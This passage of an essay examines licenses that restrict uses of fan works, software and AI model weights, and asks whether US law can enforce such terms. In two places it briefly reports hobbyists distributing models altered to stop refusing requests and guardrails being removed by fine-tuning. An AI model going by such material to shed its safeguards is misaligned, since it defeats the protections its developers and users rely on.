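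Japanese law supports this arrangement because prosecutors have traditionally needed a complaint from the owner to bring a criminal copyright case. In negotiations over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, Japan accepted that its authorities should be able to act against commercial piracy without one. Fans and manga artists worried that police, or strangers with a grudge, would then target doujinshi that the owners were happy to ignore.

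The amended law, in force since December 30, 2018, avoids this. Prosecutors can act without a complaint only if the infringer sought profit or meant to harm the owner's sales, distributed a commercially sold work in its original form, and unfairly damaged the owner's earnings. A pirate who posts scanned manga meets these conditions, but a fan who draws a new story does not, because the work is no longer in its original form. Japan thus kept its broad prohibition, but prosecutors can act against such fan works only if the rights holder complains.

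A few artists have preferred to give explicit permission. In 2013 the manga artist Ken Akamatsu helped launch a "doujin mark" that an author can print on a manga to allow fans to sell derivative comics at fairs. Most authors still don't say whether they allow such sales.

### Uma Musume and the horses' owners

The closest fan-work parallel to a behavioral-use clause comes from *Uma Musume: Pretty Derby*, a game by the Japanese company Cygames that turns famous racehorses into girls who run races. The horses' owners let Cygames use the names, and they could regret it if fans published a lot of pornography about their animals. The fans who draw it have no relationship with the owners and have not signed any agreement.

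*Uma Musume Project Staff Asks Fans to Avoid Making 'Harmful Representations'* (Sherman, 2018) reported in June 2018 that Cygames had asked fans to avoid images that the horses' owners or admirers might find unpleasant. On November 10, 2021, some months after the release of the game *Uma Musume Pretty Derby*, Cygames issued formal guidelines, which it had drafted with the agencies that manage the horses' names. It did so because some fan works were seriously damaging the horses' image, according to *Uma Musume Pretty Derby fan work guidelines established* (Yokoyama, 2021).

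Cygames' *Fan-Created Content Guidelines* ask fans not to share seven kinds of work, including violent or sexual ones and any that promote or attack a political view, religion or ideology. Cygames alone judges whether a work breaks the guidelines, does not answer questions about individual cases, and reserves the right to sue.

| | Star Trek fan films | Uma Musume fan works |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Crowdfunded films that look professional | Offending the owners of real horses |
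| Money | $50,000 limit on fundraising; no pay, sales or advertising income | No commercial activity beyond what is normal for fans |
| Content | Family friendly | No violent, sexual, political or defamatory works |
| What fans receive | A promise not to object, which the owners can withdraw | No promise, though Cygames says it does not mean to discourage fan works |

There is no public count of how many artists comply. Amber V reported in *Why does Umamusume*, an article for the gaming site Automaton, that Japanese fans generally accept the rules, although Cygames has occasionally had to remind them. This is a journalist's impression of what people post openly, so it does not cover forbidden pictures shared privately. The press reports mention requests, reminders and warnings but no lawsuit against an artist, and they do not describe how Cygames handles a particular breach.

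The game's English version, released on June 26, 2025, brought in players who had never heard of the requests and rules made in Japan over the previous seven years. Within two weeks, Cygames issued a reminder that it might take legal action, according to The Express Tribune's *Umamusume developers threaten legal action over fan-art that breaks guidelines* (2025).

In December 2025, fans showed that they would act for Cygames. The animal rights group PETA posted a bloody picture of the Umamusume character Silence Suzuka lying on the ground with a broken leg. The character is named after a champion racehorse whose handlers put him down after an injury. Fans flooded the post with criticism and organized to report PETA to Cygames in large numbers. They were angry about the use of the horse's death, and some feared that the picture would harm the company's relations with its partners and so endanger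 the game, according to Automaton's *PETA uses gory Umamusume*.

PETA had no standing in the fan community to lose, so the fans' anger did it little harm and may have helped publicize its message. It would have a better fair use argument in an American court than Peters had. Klausner faulted the *Axanar* films for containing no criticism of Star Trek, whereas PETA's picture attacked the game directly. The rule against using the characters for advocacy may be the hardest for Cygames to enforce abroad.

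### Why fans police each other

Fear of a lawsuit explains little of why fans follow these rules. Cygames is very unlikely to sue any one artist, so the expected cost of a breach is small. Fans have another reason to care, because a rights holder that loses patience can stop tolerating everyone's fan works.

Suppose 10,000 artists each value the freedom to publish their drawings at $200 a year, and one forbidden picture raises by 1% the chance that the owner will end that freedom for a year. All figures are illustrative. The expected loss to the whole group is:

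*10,000 × $200 × 1% = $20,000*

Only $2 of that loss falls on the artist who drew the picture, so if it brings in $50 from admirers, the artist still gains by posting it. The other 9,999 artists lose about $2 each, which is small but enough to make clicking a report button worthwhile. The threat to everyone therefore does little to restrain the offender directly, but it gives thousands of other people a motive to watch for violations and report them, which solves much of the owner's detection problem.

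The *Axanar* case fits this account in part. The Mary Sue's *CBS/Paramount Issue Guidelines for Star Trek Fan Films*, whose headline added "Because Axanar Ruined It for Everyone", blamed the new limits on Peters's conduct. File 770's *Axanar Takes One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* reported that several other producers publicly distanced themselves from Peters when he proposed his own, looser rules for fan films. Their disapproval did not stop him because he had his own supporters. World IP Review reported that Peters counted more than 14,000 donors, fans and supporters. The comments under *The Gathering Storm* were nearly all praise.

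Reports also need someone to act on them. YouTube removed Peters's film because the studios asked. A fan's complaint alone would not have had the same legal force, since a valid copyright notice has to come from the owner or its agent. Fans supply the information, the owner decides, and the platform carries out the decision with almost no effort from the fans or the owner. This arrangement works well only if all three take part.

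### Where it breaks down

Anonymous creators can abandon a name that has attracted criticism and start again under another. But a popular account takes years to build, so the threat of losing one restrains established artists much more than newcomers, and it doesn't restrain people who don't want an audience.

Foreign hosts weaken the owner's control further. A site outside the country may ignore complaints, and its users may have no stake in the original community. Peters's film raised a similar problem domestically. After it was removed from YouTube, copies remained on his own site, on Lane's blog and on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Lane defended his copy as journalism. Each copy would have required another notice or a lawsuit, and the audience may not have been worth the trouble.

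Profit makes an offender less sensitive to the disapproval of fans, as Peters's million-dollar campaign did, but it also makes the offender easier to find and gives the owner something to claim. That is why owners who ignore thousands of free works have acted against expensive ones. Some writers avoid the need for permission by removing the borrowed material. E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as fan fiction about the vampire novels *Twilight*, but with new names and no vampires it needed nobody's permission. The maker of a fine-tuned model can change its name, but the model still contains most of its parent's weights. To escape the license terms, the maker would have to start again from a model with a freer license.

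### Do fine-tuners have the same reasons to behave?

People who fine-tune models resemble fan artists in some ways. Many are hobbyists who work for recognition, publish on a few sites such as Hugging Face and depend on the next release from a handful of developers. They also notice each other's copying. In June 2024 a group that included Stanford students withdrew its model Llama3-V and apologized after users showed that it closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model the group had not credited.

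That episode was about credit, which fine-tuners want for their own work. There is less evidence that they defend bans on harmful uses. Hobbyists openly share versions of popular models altered to stop refusing requests, and they advertise the change as an improvement. Many fine-tuners regard a restriction as a defect in the model, unlike the many *Uma Musume* fans who see a pornographic drawing as a threat to the franchise they love.

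The threat behind the rules is also weaker for open models. Cygames could stop tolerating fan works at any time, but a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and most popular models have permissive licenses that leave it little to withdraw. It can only refuse to publish the next model, and developers make that choice mainly for commercial and safety reasons. If one bad derivative raises the chance of a refusal by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1, each of the 10,000 people in the example has an expected loss of two cents, which is too little to justify even a click.

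A narrower group might still behave like the horse game's fans. Researchers who get early access to a developer's models, or companies that need a commercial license from it, have access or a license that the developer can take away, and they know who else has the same. Hosts also answer to outsiders who can harm their business, much as Cygames answers to the horses' owners. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people under pressure from payment companies, because it could not do business without a way to take payments. The people imitated owned no rights in the weights and did not have to prove a breach of license.

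## Clauses that forbid harmful uses, from the JSON license to OpenRAIL

Civitai's ban on models of real people is a site rule, so it applies only there, while a ban in a license is meant to apply wherever the work is used. Programmers tried putting such bans in licenses for ordinary software about twenty years before anyone tried it with an AI model.

### "Good, not Evil"

In late 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford chose the permissive MIT License for sample code that handled JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, and added one line: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." In a talk that eduncan911 transcribed on GitHub, Crockford joked that the war on terror had just started and he needed to do his part. He also used the line in the licenses for later programs, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes.

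The license does not define good or evil. Crockford said that about once a year somebody wrote to say they would not use his software because other people might consider their purpose evil. An IBM lawyer also wrote about once a year to ask for a special license, because the company did not expect to do evil itself but could not answer for its customers. Crockford gave IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint for evil. Meeker (2019), in *Good and not Evil*, wrote that her clients had also asked her for years what to do about the clause.

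Distributors were less flexible. Debian, a volunteer project that assembles free software into an operating system, treats the license as non-free. In *Bug#585468*, Reichle-Schmehl (2010) reported a JSON-licensed file in a Debian package as a serious bug. Debian's package checker now flags the clause as an error, according to Debian's *Lintian tag*. Fedora, another Linux distribution, does not allow the license either, as Izdebski (2019) told a packager.

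The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open source projects, accepted the JSON license for years. Fontana reports in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016* that Ted Dunning, a member of the foundation, complained in October 2016 that the license was "substantially hindering downstream adoption". In November, the foundation's head of legal affairs announced a ban in *JSON License and Apache Projects* (Jagielski, 2016). He conceded that there had been no real outcry from users, but ruled that a license without the Open Source Initiative's approval was unacceptable. Projects that already used code under the license had until April 30, 2017 to replace it.

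Crockford refused many requests to change the license. In August 2022 he put his Java library into the public domain, according to a discussion on GitHub. Some users' lawyers still objected, partly because Japanese law does not define "public domain". Crockford does not appear to have sued anyone over the clause in the twenty years he kept it.

### The rule against limiting fields of use

Debian and Apache rejected the JSON license because it broke a rule, not because they expected anyone to sue. Bruce Perens wrote the Debian Free Software Guidelines in the late 1990s, and nine months later they became the Open Source Definition. In *Invasion of The Ethical Licenses*, Perens recalls deliberately barring discrimination against persons, groups and fields of endeavor. By "fields of endeavor" he meant essentially anything someone might want to do. He wanted the freedom to use software to extend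 to people its authors disliked.

The rule is also practical, because an operating system contains thousands of components. If a hundred of them each had its own list of forbidden uses, a drug company would have to check all hundred to find out whether any forbade animal testing. With the rule, Debian can tell users that they may run everything in its main collection for any purpose.

The Free Software Foundation applies a similar principle. Some programmers argued that "Good, not Evil" was too vague for a court to enforce, so everyone could ignore it. According to Fontana, the foundation answered that nobody can presume the clause is unenforceable. It lists the JSON license as non-free.

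### The Anti-996 License

Two later licenses were meant to be more specific than Crockford's. In March 2019 Chinese programmers started a protest page on GitHub called 996.ICU. Its name refers to working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and ending up in intensive care. Katt Gu, a lawyer, and Suji Yan, who ran the startup where she worked, supported the protest with a license that requires any company using the software to obey local labor laws and International Labour Organization standards.

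Gu drafted the license in about seven hours, according to the pair's account in RadicalxChange (2019). More than 90 projects adopted it in the first weeks, Quartz reported, and by the end of May its drafters counted hundreds, including some that commercial companies used. Meeker noted in *996 ICU and Ethos Licensing* (2019) that the license makes obeying labor law a condition. Such wording would help an infringement claim in an American court, as it did in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. But making employees work 72 hours a week involves no copying, so the claim would probably fail for the same reason Blizzard's did.

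The Free Software Foundation quickly classed the license as non-free. A critic quoted in Vice pointed out that adding the license to copyleft code breaks the copyleft terms, which allow no further restrictions.

In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court declared the 996 schedule illegal after reviewing ten cases in which employers had denied workers overtime benefits. The court relied on existing labor law, and the economist Bruce Pang told Fortune (2021) that its statement signaled stricter enforcement of that law. The protest may have helped make overwork a public issue, but nobody appears to have used the license against an employer.

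### The Hippocratic License

The American programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in 2019. Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019) quotes its original clause, which barred activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" people's well-being in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The clause also covered economic well-being, which troubled companies that compete by taking customers from rivals.

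In early 2020 the maintainers of vcr adopted the license. Programmers use this library to record a program's web requests and replay them in tests, and more than 15,000 other projects depended on it. A lawyer's assessment for Sonar, a software company that used vcr, predicted three reactions:

- Most users would never notice the change, so some might infringe copyright without knowing it.
- More careful companies would compare the license with a list of approved ones and reject it without reading it. They would stay on version 5.0.0, the last under the MIT License.
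- A very small number would read the terms and try to decide whether they could comply.

The lawyer sympathized with the license's aims but kept the company on the MIT version. One worry was that, because the license required companies to obey the law, a small labor violation that would normally bring a modest fine could also end a company's right to use the software. Another was that the copyright owner could end the license over an unproven allegation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) reported that other critics also found the restrictions hard to comply with.

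Debian's experience matched the first two predictions. Debian checks licenses as a matter of principle, but it packaged a restricted version of vcr in March 2020 and another that December. It missed the problem for nearly a year, until a developer pointed it out in March 2021 in Debian's *ruby-vcr* (2021), a mailing list thread, and proposed removing the library and disabling the tests of five packages that used it. The maintainers went back to version 5.0.0 instead, according to the changelog from Debian (2021).

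The maintainers of vcr kept the Hippocratic License. RubyGems' *vcr 6.3.0* (2024) lists both that license and MIT, and gives about 153.5 million downloads for the library. That total includes the older MIT versions, so it does not measure how many users accepted the restrictions.

Version 3.0 of the license goes further than any clause discussed so far by letting victims of human rights abuses sue the user responsible. This would remove the standing problem that the Vizio case exposed. The Organization for Ethical Source, which publishes the license, acknowledges that no court has tested it. The legal group that helped write it offers adopters free advice but does not litigate for them.

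### From software to models: the RAIL licenses

AI researchers took up the idea because they disliked having to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and keeping it private. In a 2022 conference paper, Danish Contractor and colleagues proposed Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which allow reuse but forbid named harmful uses. The idea dates from 2018, according to *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024), which Contractor co-wrote. An "OpenRAIL" license allows any use, modification or redistribution outside its list of forbidden uses, provided that the list goes with the model.

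The first prominent example was BLOOM, a multilingual language model that the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022. Among other things, its license forbids breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion followed that August under a closely related license, CreativeML Open RAIL-M. Some of that license's main prohibitions add more to existing law than others.

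| Forbidden use | Is it usually illegal already? |
|---|---|
| Breaking any applicable law | Yes, by definition |
| Exploiting or harming minors | Mostly |
| Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Often, for employers, landlords and lenders |
| Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Defamation and serious harassment are; disparagement usually is not |
| Spreading false information to harm others | Sometimes |
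| Automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights | Depends on the country |
| Giving medical advice | Depends on who gives it and how |
| Producing information for police, courts or immigration offices | Usually not |

When a use is already illegal, the license mainly gives the developer a claim alongside the victim's or the state's. Only the clauses on lawful conduct change what a user may do, and they are also the broadest. A ban on disparaging others, for example, arguably covers a cartoon that mocks a politician. The license's list of forbidden uses does not mention weapons. Seven of the eight licenses that McDuff and colleagues compared forbade harassment, but only two forbade building military weapons.

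Under the pass-through clause, the use restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any agreement for sharing the model or a derivative. A licensee must also make all of its own users comply.

### A fine-tune of a fine-tune

Suppose a lab publishes an image model under this license. Ana trains it further on portraits and publishes the result. Ben fine-tunes Ana's model to imitate phone snapshots and publishes that. Carl downloads Ben's model and makes humiliating pictures of a former colleague, Dana, which the license forbids.

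| | If everyone passes the terms on | If Ben leaves the terms out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Promises the lab to avoid the listed uses and bind her users | The same |
| Ben | Promises Ana the same, and perhaps the lab too | Breaks his promise |
| Carl | Promises Ben to avoid the listed uses, and breaks that promise | Has promised nobody anything |
| Dana | Is not a party to any promise | Is not a party to any promise |

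If everyone passes the terms on, Ben has the clearest contract claim against Carl, but Ben has lost nothing and may not know who Carl is. The lab and Ana would have to argue that Carl's promise extends to them too. Dana has the strongest reason to act, but to enforce the license she would have to argue that she is a third-party beneficiary, as the Software Freedom Conservancy does in its case against Vizio.

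If Ben leaves the terms out, nobody has a contract claim against Carl. The lab could still argue that Carl never had permission to copy its weights, if copyright protects them at all. That claim would not depend on what Carl drew, so it would apply equally to someone who downloaded Ben's model to make birthday cards.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell worked through a similar chain in early 2023, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. He points out that the pass-through clause requires people to make the restrictions enforceable. It does not require anyone to enforce them, and it does not say who may. The clause's second sentence says licensees must require their users "to comply", and Mitchell would have added "agree to", because agreement is what makes a contract. He could not tell whether requiring compliance means warning violators, threatening them or suing them.

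In Mitchell's example, BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him online. Mitchell did not know whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

Mitchell described a stronger license that would clearly bind users to the restrictions, require developers down the line to enforce them and let earlier contributors step in. Developers would have to report suspected violations up the chain, and people harmed by a forbidden use could sue. These changes would help Dana if she could identify Carl. They would also make Ana and Ben responsible for policing strangers, which few hobbyists would accept in return for a free model.

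### How many models carry such clauses

Four measurements of adoption give different pictures.

| Study | What it measured | Share with use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, January 2024 | 174,163 licensed model pages on Hugging Face | 24.0% |
| McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* | Almost 650,000 licensed pages, out of 1.7 million | 12.1% |
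| Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Downloads of 2,875 popular models | 14.5% in 2023, 9.7% in 2025 |
| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | The 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2% |

The first two studies counted the license labels on model pages. The 24.0% share in January 2024 covers only licenses with the RAIL name, and had grown from 1% in September 2022, largely because of Stable Diffusion. Adding the 3,566 models under the Llama 2 license, which has similar restrictions, raises the share to 26%. The 2025 count combines all licenses with such restrictions. Its 12.1% must be a share of licensed models, because the same study reports 61.5% for open source licenses, and 61.5% of all 1.7 million pages would be more than the number with any license. That implies about 79,000 restricted models, up roughly three quarters from about 45,000 in 2024. Their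 share still fell by more than half because other licenses grew faster.

Longpre and colleagues weighted models by downloads. They took the 200 most-downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, which made up about half of all downloads, and paid trained annotators to record details that Hugging Face's data often lacks. Models with an acceptable use policy fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. In 2025, models under licenses that allow open use accounted for 55.1% of downloads, and models with no documented license for 31.2%. A figure caption in the study describes licenses with these policies as the main replacement for open ones, which does not fit this decline.

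Chae and colleagues counted each of the top 500 models once, regardless of its number of downloads. Their 21.2% combines the 17.8% of models with a custom license that includes use restrictions and the 3.4% from Google's Gemma family, which has a separate use policy.

These measures can give different results even at the same moment. On a hypothetical site with 1,000 licensed models, 240 are hobbyists' versions of one restricted image model, each downloaded 50 times. Ten permissive models have 20,000 downloads each, and the other 750, also permissive, have 50 each. Restricted models make up 24% of the site's models, about 5% of its downloads and none of its ten most downloaded models. Their share of downloads could instead exceed their share of models if a few very popular models had restrictions and most small ones did not. Studies also differ in whether they count a policy that sits outside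 the license and whether they include models with no license in the total.

None of the four studies measured whether anyone obeys the restrictions. A model often inherits its label from its parent model, so tens of thousands of labels may reflect one lab's decision. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". A code scanner may show that a product contains a restricted model, but not how people use it.

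### Can the clauses work without lawsuits?

Supporters of these licenses don't expect many lawsuits. They argue that the clauses make the limits clear to honest users, give hosts a reason to remove harmful models, and influence companies that have lawyers. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that corporations have legal teams to ensure that they comply with the agreements they adopt. Mitchell partly agrees, and thinks a credible legal threat can work well against people who read the terms and know they could be found.

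There is some evidence that honest users pay attention to these clauses. Some people who wrote to Crockford had given up using his software because they were unsure whether they were allowed to. But these were scrupulous people with harmless purposes, and nothing suggests that the clause deterred anyone with a bad purpose. Most users never read the terms, as Sonar's lawyer predicted and Debian's slow reaction to vcr confirmed. McDuff and colleagues, who support such licenses, interviewed four developers who had adopted them about what they expected the restrictions to achieve, but did not study users. A clause probably guides users best when it names a specific practice that a well-meaning person might not recognize as risky, such as giving medical advice with an untested model.

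The argument about hosts has less support. If a model's page advertises a forbidden purpose, the developer can cite the parent model's license in a complaint, and the host can cite it when removing the model. But hosts can remove models without a license clause, as Civitai's ban shows. The adoption studies counted licenses, not removals, so they don't show how often a removal depended on a use clause. In the best-documented software removals, Debian and Apache dropped or replaced code because its license contained a use clause, not because anyone had violated one.

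The effect on **companies with lawyers** is the best supported of the three, though it is not quite what supporters want. IBM asked for an exemption, Sonar stayed on the old version of vcr, and Apache's projects had to find replacements. Each organization avoided the clause, and none is known to have changed a harmful practice because of it. Avoiding a clause is often the cheapest option. If a company would pay $15,000 for a legal review of a restricted model and sees a 1% chance of a dispute costing $500,000, the clause has an expected cost of $20,000, so the company will choose an equally good model under a permissive license. These figures are illustrative, but companies do have alternatives, since Qwen and many other strong models have permissive licenses.

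PEReN, a French government center that advises digital regulators, prefers open models whose license rules out unethical uses, according to McDuff and colleagues. Public bodies that follow its advice would give developers a reason to keep such clauses. But most commercial users have an incentive to avoid them, so a developer that wants those users has a reason to drop them. The falling share of downloads that go to models with use restrictions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, and Qwen's popularity alone would lower the restricted share, whatever Alibaba's reasons for choosing a permissive license.

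## Whether the law lets a developer bind users of released weights

The companies that avoided Crockford's clause and the Hippocratic License assumed that somebody might be able to enforce them. That assumption is weaker for model weights than for software. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a developer who publishes weights probably owns no copyright in them and has only a doubtful contract claim. They knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over such terms, even though people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people, which its license would prohibit.

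### Copyright in weights

American copyright requires a human author. In guidance issued in March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts a generative model to a client giving "instructions to a commissioned artist". Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare does not choose the rhymes or the words, so the Office will not register the poem. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers and nobody decides their individual values.

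A separate objection to copyright in weights is that section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. Courts have refused to protect purely functional parts of ordinary programs on this ground.

The best argument for copyright in weights also starts from ordinary software. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright covers a program even in the form of 1s and 0s that only a machine reads. People who download a model copy the whole file, whereas defendants in the cases about functional elements had generally copied only a part, such as an interface. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike machine code, do not derive from text that a programmer wrote. A developer could reply that its training code, its mixture of data and its instructions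 about the model's behavior together serve as that text. This reply is weakened by the fact that a compiler turns the same source code into much the same machine code every time, while repeating the same training from a different random start produces different weights.

A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a telephone directory was not creative enough for copyright, but it set a low standard, and a person who picks each example by hand might meet it. An illustrator who trains an adapter on 200 of her own drawings owns the drawings and perhaps the selection. But a derivative work has to be substantially similar to its original, and the adapter is a file of numbers that resembles none of the drawings. If the model's output reproduced one of them, she could object to the copying of that drawing, but this would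 not give her a claim to the weights.

Large developers are in a worse position than the illustrator, because they filter web pages by automatic rules and own few of the pages. They also have a reason not to argue that weights store copies of the training data, since authors suing them make that argument. The software that runs a model is probably copyrightable, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

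In 2026, Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, though they considered protection unlikely. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., confirmed in March 2025 that an author must be human under copyright law. That case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, so the judges did not have to decide how much human choice authorship requires. A developer could test whether its weights qualify by applying to register them. If the Copyright Office refused, the developer could still sue an infringer and ask the judge to disagree with the Office.

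Without copyright in the weights, a developer would lose most of its leverage. The credit requirement in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* was enforceable because Katzer needed permission to copy. If no one owned the weights, users would not need permission to copy them, and the developer could not sue for infringement, claim statutory damages or send a valid copyright takedown notice. A credit requirement in a permissive license would be as hard to enforce as a ban on weapons work.

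### Who has agreed to the terms

A contract can restrict the use of something that copyright does not protect, but only for people who agreed to it. To decide whether an online user agreed, American courts mostly look at how the terms were presented. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated a "clickwrap", which makes the user click to accept, as enforceable, and a "browsewrap", which merely posts the terms on the site, as unenforceable. A "sign-in wrap", a notice near a button saying that use of the site is subject to the terms, falls in between. Meta's Llama models and Stability AI's image models require a click to accept on their official pages, so a company that downloaded them there would have trouble denying that it agreed.

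Many users never clicked to accept any terms. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI's own demonstration page for one of its models did not link to any terms. People also regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. A use policy published alongside a standard open source license is even weaker. Chae and colleagues point out that the Apache 2.0 license does not require acceptance and that its broad grant of rights is incompatible with a list of forbidden uses.

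The argument that users can form a contract without clicking "I agree" rests on notice and repeated conduct. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit held a company to terms that appeared with each answer from a database of website owners, because the company knew the terms and kept sending queries every day. A model's page on Hugging Face normally names the license near the top, and the license file often sits in the same folder as the weights. A company whose engineers return for every new version would struggle to claim that it never noticed the license. The argument is much weaker against a hobbyist whose script fetched the files without opening the page. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarizes the law, would treat a visit to a website as acceptance of its terms. Henderson and Lemley call that position extreme and say that courts have not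 gone so far.

A contract also needs something given in exchange for the user's promise. The developer supplies the file to anyone who downloads it from the official page. Someone who gets the same file from a stranger, as Carl got Ben's model in the earlier example, receives nothing directly from the developer.

Courts have sometimes enforced terms that travel with a product and are shown to each new user. A weights file displays nothing when it loads, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that there is any property for such terms to attach to. If Ben clicked to accept the lab's license and then passed the weights to Carl without the terms, the lab could sue Ben, but a judgment against him would not stop Carl from using the weights.

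### When copyright law displaces the contract

A user who clicked to accept the license can still make Vizio's argument that copyright law preempts the contract claim. That argument failed for Vizio because the claim was for source code, which copyright law gives nobody a right to receive. The question is harder for a license on weights, because the developer may be using a contract to get control that copyright law denies it.

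The most helpful precedent for developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a license that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the license even while assuming that copyright did not protect the listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. Many other courts follow this reasoning. Zeidenberg's case closely resembles that of a company that accepts a noncommercial model license and then sells access to the model.

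The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. Fans had transcribed song lyrics on the website Genius, whose terms forbade copying, and the transcriptions appeared in Google's search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim, because a promise not to copy gave Genius the same control that copyright gives an owner. The order is not binding precedent, but the court had already held that copyright law displaced a contract claim in a published 2019 decision.

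A San Francisco federal judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X, which sued for breach of its terms, among other claims. Alsup asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test called conflict preemption. He concluded that X was trying to build "its own private copyright system" over posts it did not own. Its terms would have overridden fair use and restricted material that Congress had left free.

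Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies, and he thought that state privacy laws should survive preemption. His ruling does not bind other judges. But an open-weight license also offers the same terms to everyone, for material that copyright probably does not protect.

Developers have one more answer to preemption. The Copyright Act's preemption section covers only material of the general kind that copyright deals with. Most courts include unprotected material of that kind, such as facts, but the Eleventh Circuit held in 2004 that ideas fall outside the section and that state law may therefore protect them. Henderson and Lemley consider that ruling mistaken. A developer could still cite it to argue that weights are a method of operation, which neither copyright nor preemption covers, but that is also the strongest argument against the developer's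 own copyright in the weights.

### Noncommercial, anti-competitive and responsible-use terms

Preemption does not threaten every clause equally. Henderson and Lemley's predictions for someone who did accept the terms come out roughly as follows.

| | Noncommercial | Anti-competitive | Responsible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Free for research, closed to business | Llama 2's ban on using the model or its output to improve rival language models | Ban on impersonating real people |
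| Courts that follow *ProCD* | Almost certainly survives | May survive, but could become a test case | Likely survives |
| Second Circuit | Doubtful | Probably preempted | May survive, because the objection is to the purpose |
| Judge Alsup's test | At risk | Most at risk | At risk, though public policy favors it |
| Other obstacles | Excludes some users at any price | Antitrust law and copyright misuse | Vague wording |

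Anti-competitive terms are the hardest to enforce, because they restrict copying and adapting most directly and because courts also object to them on other grounds. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a copyright because the owner's license barred customers from competing for 99 years. A model developer that claims fair use to train on other people's web pages would also have to explain why nobody may train on its model's output. In July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's output to train other models from the Llama 3.1 license and instead required that the names of derivative models begin with "Llama".

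A noncommercial clause works somewhat like a price, and courts seldom preempt a promise to pay, but a flat ban keeps businesses out whatever they offer. A developer could strengthen its position by stating a fee for commercial use in the license, so that a company that breaks the clause owes a known sum. Judge Alsup would be less persuaded, because he counted X's wish for payment against the company.

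Responsible-use terms have the most ways to survive. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a group that used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the purpose of the copying and the damage to its reputation, which copyright law doesn't address. Specific terms that have little to do with copying are the safest. But Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened to collect money from users who infringed someone else's intellectual property, and a claim on that basis would probably fail. A private contract can also forbid hate speech that the First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning.

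Henderson and Lemley expect developers to sue over competition long before they sue over harm to strangers. Developers that collect training data from the web may avoid both kinds of suit, because a ruling that strengthened their own terms would also strengthen the terms of the websites they copy from. Even a weak clause can deter conscientious people. The use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids removing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so a scientist would violate it by testing how easily the model's refusals can be removed.

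How a user gets the model matters as much as the type of clause. Suppose two companies break a noncommercial clause. One accepted the license by clicking on the official page, and the other downloaded a fine-tuned copy whose uploader had dropped the terms. The probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation treats the copyright and contract claims as independent.

| | Clicked to accept | Got a copy without terms |
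|---|---|---|
| Chance that the copyright claim succeeds | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that a contract exists | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that the contract survives preemption | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the developer wins on at least one claim | 61% | 18% |

Losing the label cuts the company's expected cost of a breach by more than two thirds, even if the developer is just as likely to find and sue the company. If the developer's copyright claim were certain to succeed, the two companies would face the same risk.

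### Hacking laws, trade secrets and rights outside the United States

Developers have looked for substitutes for copyright in other American statutes, but few fit. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work, but in 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that bypassing a model's guardrails, or removing them by fine-tuning, does not break this rule. The federal law against hacking does not help either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully open a file do not commit hacking by using it for a forbidden purpose. A person who downloads weights may open all of them.

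Trade secret law can protect weights that a company keeps on its own servers, but publishing them ends the secret. State claims such as unjust enrichment usually fail when they rest on copying, because copyright law preempts them.

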